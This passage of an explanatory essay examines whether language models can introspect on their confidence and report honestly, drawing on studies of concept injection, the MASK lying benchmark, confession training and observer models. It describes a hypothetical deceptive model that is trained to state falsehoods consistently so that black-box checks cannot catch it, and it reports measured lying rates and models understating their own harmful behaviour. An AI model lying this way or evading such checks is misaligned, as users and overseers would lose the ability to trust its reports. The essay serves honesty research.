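In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences with labels calculated from its own hidden states, then had to label new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B did well. But some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so the model could have succeeded by noticing that "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, which gave a direction in the hidden states with no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

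Other labels came from the directions along which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes it. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model had learned and a claim in its prompt, for example that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict the strength of one of its competing "beliefs" on a three-level scale. For the learned belief, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict, scored 50% and 57%.

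These controls show that success on the original tasks didn't require access to the models' hidden states. They don't show that the models lack that access, because a model might be able to report a meaningful state and still fail to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples. Success in confidence studies may not require access either, since Seo and colleagues could predict Llama's errors fairly well from the question alone.

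Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. Singh and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's (1997) work on how people judge their own memory. These judgements can depend on cues, such as how familiar something seems, rather than on access to the memory itself.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found directions in Gemma 2's hidden states that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't. Strengthening the "unknown" directions made the chat version decline questions about well-known people and places, while strengthening the "known" directions made it invent facts about unfamiliar names.

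In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch the refusal off. So it says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but says it doesn't know which sport the invented Michael Batkin plays. The answer about Batkin is a correct report of the model's own knowledge, but the model gives it because it failed to recognise the name, not because it searched its memory for his sport and found nothing.

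The difference appears when the name is familiar to the model but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. It could make the same kind of mistake on the album question, because a model can know a great deal about Carrie Underwood without knowing when *Cry Pretty* went Gold.

Different models recognize different names, so name recognition could still give a model a small advantage over an outsider in predicting its own correctness. But a confidence report based on it would reflect how familiar the singer is, and the user would read it as a report about the date.

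### Reports of injected concepts

Researchers can rule out cues in the input by changing a model's hidden states while leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this in a separate 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, after telling Claude models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the hidden states, and then asked whether the model noticed anything. The models sometimes detected the injection and rarely reported one that hadn't happened.

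Critics question what the models detected. Hahami and colleagues found that injections can make a model more likely to say yes in general. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in these trials. They still couldn't tell the prompt trials from real injections when they were also allowed to answer that someone had manipulated the text.

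This suggests that the models detect something unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor its own states without identifying what caused them, so the failure doesn't rule out introspection.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder to pass through a general tendency to say yes. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. (The researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials.)

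They also found two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports an injection, and "router" heads influence which position it names. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the model mostly answer "none", even when the router heads supplied a position. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into an answer.

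The gate heads are evidence of a separate step between the change and the report, but they don't settle the dispute, because a simple rule could also have two steps. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the internal change, but the program wouldn't represent the change as a fact about itself.

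The location of an injection may also be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11%). By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even before any training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A model that learns to report something this easy to detect may not be able to report anything subtler, such as whether it is guessing.

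Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report introspection only if it is accurate and caused by the process it describes. Instead of using injections, they studied preferences the model had learned. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences. One character might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. They never trained the model to describe these preferences.

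Partway through training, the model's choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of how it chose were poor (0.25). Later, its choices had improved only to 0.92, while its descriptions had reached 0.83. Because the preferences were random, common sense couldn't explain the improvement in its descriptions.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. They compared 32 pairs of models, each with one model that was accurate about itself and one that wasn't. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. So in the accurate models, the same parts of the network seem to produce both the choice and the description. The fourth claim needs this kind of evidence, but this result comes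 from one narrow task and concerns preferences rather than confidence.

### What a study of confidence would need

No study described so far has tested all of this for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues came closest. They changed a hidden state in Gemma, and the model's stated confidence changed too. This shows that the state affects the report, but not that the report is about the state or that an outsider couldn't have done as well.

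A better study would first specify what the confidence report is about. "How sure are you?" could refer to the chance that the date is right or the chance that the model would give it again. The second is easier to test because, at a stated temperature, it depends only on the model. The model should give short answers without reasoning first, because when it reasons, it often can't predict its answer.

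The study would also have to separate the model's knowledge from cues in the question. Researchers could do this by training a model on text about invented albums by invented singers, choosing at random how often each singer appears and which dates the text gives. The table shows what confidence the model should report if it relies on the singer's name and if it relies on its own answer distribution.

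| Singer in the training text | Album's date in the training text | Confidence if it follows the name | Confidence if it follows the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears often | Always the same | High | High |
| Appears often | Two dates, equally often | High | About 50% |
| Appears often | Never given | High | Low |
| Appears only with the date | Always the same | Low | High |

The values in the last column are only expectations, so the researchers would sample each answer many times to measure the actual distribution. A second copy of the model, trained on a different random assignment, could act as the outsider. Both copies would learn to state confidence from the same marked examples, then predict themselves and each other on new albums. They would be equally capable, and the questions would contain no clue about which copy had learned what. Any advantage a copy had in predicting itself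 would therefore have to come from its own weights and hidden states.

To support the fourth claim, the researchers would then need to change the state that the confidence report describes. They could insert hidden states from a copy that had learned two dates for an album into a copy that had learned only one. If the second copy's answers then split between the two dates, its stated confidence should fall to about 50%. As a control, they could add a sentence like "many people get this date wrong" to the prompt. If the model's answers stayed the same, its stated confidence should too.

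Passing these tests would support the claim that the report comes from the state it describes. It wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter standard, because a simple readout of the date's probability would also pass. For that standard, they draw on research on human confidence, including a 2017 paper by Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw. In a first-order account, the same evidence produces both a person's choice and their confidence in it, while in a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice. Both accounts predict more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, so researchers have to distinguish them using cases where their predictions differ.

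Researchers can also examine a language model's internals. A second-order account would gain support if disabling part of the network left the answers unchanged but made the stated confidence useless for telling which answers were correct, and if the model also used that part for other decisions about its own knowledge, such as whether to look up the date.

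## What does this mean for honest self-report?

Much of the interest in whether models know themselves comes from AI safety researchers, who want models to report honestly on themselves. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their account, an honest assistant gives accurate information, is calibrated, and is honest about its own capabilities and knowledge, and ideally about its internal state, "insofar as that information is available to it".

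Askell and colleagues add that imitating a humble, honest expert isn't enough. An expert who says "I'd have to look up the exact date" is describing the limits of their own memory. A model could learn to say the same about any obscure album, whether or not it had learned the release date.

*Truthful AI* (2021) separates honesty from truthfulness. An honest system says what it believes, while a truthful one avoids saying what is false, so a model that sincerely gives the wrong date is honest but not truthful. Evans, who co-wrote it, notes that a truthful system needn't know much, because it can answer vaguely or not at all.

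Honesty is harder to check than truthfulness because checking it requires evidence about what the system believes. *Truthful AI* partly avoids this problem by counting a system's falsehoods as lies if some process, such as training, actively selected for them. Researchers at Anthropic instead call a statement a lie if the model that made it believes it is false.

An external estimator can warn a user about a wrong answer without making the model more honest. Suppose a model answers, without qualification, that *Cry Pretty* went Gold on September 14, and an estimator labels the answer "20% likely". The label helps the user, but the model's own answer is still unqualified.

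### Three models that never change their answer

Suppose three models each give the same date for the album in all ten runs.

- The mistaken model has learned September 14. It gives that date and says it is 95% sure.
- The hedging model has learned October 23 and always gives it, but says it is only 40% sure because its training rewarded modest replies.
- The deceptive model has learned October 23, but it says it is 95% sure of September 14 because someone trained it to mislead people about the album.

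The table shows what each kind of estimator would report, assuming that the external estimator knows the right date.

| | Mistaken model | Hedging model | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| External estimator | Low | High | Low |
| Verbal confidence | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Is the date right? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the model believe the date it gives? | Yes | Yes | No |
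| Does the stated confidence match the belief? | Yes | No | No |

Agreement is the same for all three models. The external estimator correctly flags both wrong dates. A user who relied on verbal confidence would doubt only the hedging model, which has the right date.

No combination of the three scores separates the mistaken model from the deceptive one, because the two models produce the same text. Low spread shows that a model reliably gives the same answer, but it may do so because it believes the answer or because it was trained to give a false one. High spread is ambiguous too, because a model that knew the right date but made up a new false one each time would look uncertain.

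Telling the mistaken and deceptive models apart requires other evidence. If someone asked both models to put several events from autumn 2018 in order, the deceptive model might place the certification in October. A probe on its hidden states might also find the right date. But if the deceptive model's answers stayed consistent with the false date under every prompt, no black-box test could distinguish it from a mistaken model.

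### Inferring a belief from neutral questions

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look for lies by comparing a model's answers to different prompts. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement that would read better with a different figure.
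2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no statements, ask two more indirect questions.
3. Have another language model work out which figure, or which side of a yes-or-no statement, each reply supports. A program then compares the results.

If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. A pressured answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, and a vague one counts as evasion. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has "no belief" and can't count as lying. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

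The published lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have made these models look better and missed their lower honesty.

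The step that identifies a belief is itself a small consistency-based estimator. If a model's answers about the album are split 70%, 20% and 10% between three dates, three answers will all match about 35% of the time. So the test could find a belief in one run and none in the next. The two extra questions help with yes-or-no statements. A model that guessed at random would give five matching answers only about 6% of the time. Its pressured answer would contradict them in half of those cases, so about 3% of its guesses would look like lies.

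Steady answers are a more serious problem. MASK assumes that a model has no reason to lie when the prompt is neutral, which is false for the deceptive model. That model answers September 14 both under neutral prompts and under pressure, so the test would classify it as honest with an inaccurate belief. The mistaken model would get the same classification, correctly.

Ren and colleagues report that larger models pass the consistency check more often, and take this as evidence that models have beliefs. But larger models also repeat a greater share of their errors in every sample, and post-training can make answers less varied without adding knowledge. These effects could partly explain why larger models pass more often.

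The test also assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not which facts it recalls. Ren and colleagues support this assumption by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence. However, Simhi and colleagues found that models could get a question wrong when the prompt gave them no reason to answer falsely, even though they had answered it correctly six times before. If a pressure prompt had the same effect, the test would count the error as a lie, because Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their examples and don't check for it separately.

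One of MASK's six types of example avoids much of this difficulty. The system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The prompt shows what information the model had, so researchers don't need to infer a belief from repeated answers.

Ren and colleagues also checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the test in 83.6% of the cases that the test had labelled clearly honest or clearly lying. This agreement supports the labels, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the earlier conversation was still in GPT-4o's context, and another model reading it might have spotted the same falsehoods.

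In 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict where they would lie in the MASK benchmark. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their own lying rates at 0.20 if they were asked about themselves and at 0.37 if they were asked about AI agents in general. When models saw their own past lying rates instead, the correlation was 0.21, while a separate model with the same record reached 0.66. Models understate their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, but understating every rate by the same amount wouldn't lower a correlation. So on this test, a separate model predicted when a model would lie better than the model itself did.

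### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train models directly to report honestly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded a model for admitting its misbehaviour. According to Yona and colleagues, the model learned to confess to intentional violations, but the skill didn't transfer to hallucinations. They conclude that training can't make a model report errors it doesn't represent internally.

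This explanation fits the mistaken model, which has nothing to confess because, unlike the deceptive model, it has not learned the right date. But it may be too strong as an account of hallucinations in general. Tan and colleagues' probes detected many errors that a model repeated in every sample, so some hidden states contain a sign of these errors. The training may have failed to connect that sign to the model's output.

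Whether a model admits failure can also depend on chance variation in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, so a program can check every answer. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that already tended to admit failed attempts, then trained it in 20 separate runs, rewarding it for solving puzzles but not for admitting failure. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

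Small random differences during training could change how often a model admitted failure. Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random draws in later sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Larger models also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, although their success at the puzzles varied more too.

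One copy is unlikely to have known about eight times as many of its failures as another. Feng and colleagues found that adding a message that the answer was wrong did little to make admissions more consistent, while supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. They say their results can't show whether a model that doesn't admit an error failed to notice it or noticed it without reporting it. A low rate of admission is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know about its errors.

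In another experiment, the model had to begin some replies with "Thanks for the question." When no rule determined which replies, the share that began this way varied from 0% to 90% between training runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated which ones, 19 of 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. This is a reason to reward honest reports explicitly, as confession training does, because rewarding only correct answers leaves honest reporting largely to chance.

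*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes a broader approach. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant and earns rewards only for accuracy. Some training questions asked what the assistant would do next. Others asked about a reply the assistant had written under an instruction hidden from the observer, such as to talk like a pirate.

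They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training, including lying, cheating on coding tasks and changing an ethical judgement to please the user. The table gives the average AUROC over five evaluations.

| Who judged the assistant's behaviour | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Qwen after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
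| The original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The researchers take the last two rows as evidence of privileged access, since both models are larger than Qwen and learned from the same data. But an outside model without that training did much better than either, so their scores understate how well an outsider can do. The observer led the strongest outsider by 0.08, but the lead disappeared when both reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822). The researchers also didn't train Qwen to judge the other models, so the results can't fully separate self-knowledge from differences in general ability.

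The observer may have a simple advantage on the test for lies, which labels an answer as a lie if the assistant changed it under pressure. The observer could answer the question itself and check whether the assistant's answer matched. Since the two share weights, the observer's answer is a good guide to what the assistant would have said without pressure. That would still be privileged access, but it wouldn't detect a falsehood that the assistant would tell even without pressure. The researchers didn't test models with hidden objectives, and they leave open whether the observer introspects or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

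Even so, this is the most encouraging result so far for training honest reports. After the observer was trained, asking the assistant directly also worked much better, with the AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The cause is unclear, but the change extended beyond the observer role.

### Faithful wording or an outside predictor?

Yona and colleagues argue that developers should aim for models that express their own uncertainty faithfully, because withholding doubtful answers means withholding too many right ones. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate, whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, has to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce the error rate to 5%. If it answered 100 questions, it would withhold 39 of the 75 it got right. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

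A model whose wording matches its confidence can keep all 75. If it is 60% confident in a group of answers, it can offer them as hypotheses, much as a doctor distinguishes a suspected condition from a firm diagnosis. The remaining errors are those where the model is confident but wrong. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge can fix them.

The experiments on predicting correctness suggest aiming for good estimates of whether an answer is right, even if they come from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues found that predictors trained on several models' records did better than those trained on one model's, and Pinocchio ranked answers far better than the models' stated confidence did. An outside predictor can also catch an honest mistake. A model that was confident in a wrong date and said so would get a perfect score for faithfulness while misleading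 the user, but an estimator that had the correct date would flag the answer.

An outside predictor is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, if it has learned from marked answers to similar questions. This person doesn't need to know whether the model was sincere. Withholding answers based on the predictor's score would still withhold some correct ones, since Pinocchio's AUROC is close to 0.85, but the score can appear beside the answer as a warning.

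Faithful wording is more useful when nobody has an answer key, as with questions about unpublished research. Developers can take the training targets from the model's own samples without grading any answers. The user then learns how consistently the model gives the same answer, but this indicates how likely the answer is to be correct only if the model is also calibrated on such questions.

Yona and colleagues also argue that an AI agent needs to be aware of its own uncertainty to decide when to search for information and whether to trust what it finds. But a developer could give the agent a score from an outside predictor before each decision, and the agent could act on it without any introspection. The need for good decisions therefore doesn't settle which approach is better. In a long task, the predictor would have to score every intermediate step, which would be difficult in practice.

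Neither approach is enough to tell whether the model is being honest. A predictor of correctness doesn't estimate sincerity. Researchers measure faithful wording by comparing the model's words with its repeated answers, and the deceptive model would get a perfect score.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The stakes are higher for questions with no answer key or outside expert. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) wanted evidence about whether AI systems have desires, pain or conscious experience, any of which could make their treatment a moral matter. They consider current models' statements on these subjects unreliable, because models can repeat what people write or what training has rewarded.

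Perez and Long propose training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as "Do you know the answer to question Q?" or "What would your response to question Q be?" The researchers would then test it on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. If it did well, they could have somewhat more trust in its answers about desire or pain. Perez and Long say they aren't confident that this will work.

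In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (including Perez and Long) describe a similar hope for safety, that models could accurately report their beliefs and goals.

Perez and Long recognise that a model could learn to answer the training questions without introspection. They advise researchers not to let the model judge its competence by generating many answers and drawing conclusions from them, which is how a consistency-based estimator works. They also suggest training a control model on similar questions that aren't about itself. One model would learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the control "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the first model is more likely than the control to say that it has desires, they would count the difference as introspective evidence.

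The results on confidence are a problem for this plan. Perez and Long argue that if some training questions reward introspection, a model will need it to reach the highest possible accuracy. But in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the self-advantage in predicting correctness was only about 0.01 when the predictor saw just the question. A model could therefore learn nearly everything the training rewards by judging how hard questions are. That skill wouldn't help it say whether it has desires, because there is no difficulty to judge. Its answer would probably still come from human writing and earlier training.

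The control wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Training on questions about "you" could change how a model talks about itself in general, and Blandfort and Pawar found that replacing "capable AI agents" with "you" made reports more flattering without making them more accurate. The two models could then give different answers about desire for reasons unrelated to introspection.

Introspection may be more useful for other checkable questions than it is for confidence. Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted properties of its own short answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, after both had trained on Llama's behaviour. But the training didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record could improve narrow predictions. However, it also changed the behaviour being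 predicted, and the gains didn't transfer broadly.

The observer's training transferred to new kinds of question, which is the sort of evidence Perez and Long ask for. But researchers could check the answers to all of those questions against the assistant's behaviour, and an observer with a good model of that behaviour could have answered them. Perez and Long, however, want a report of pain to be evidence of a state that behaviour alone can't confirm, so they also propose looking inside the model to see whether plausible internal states help cause its reports.
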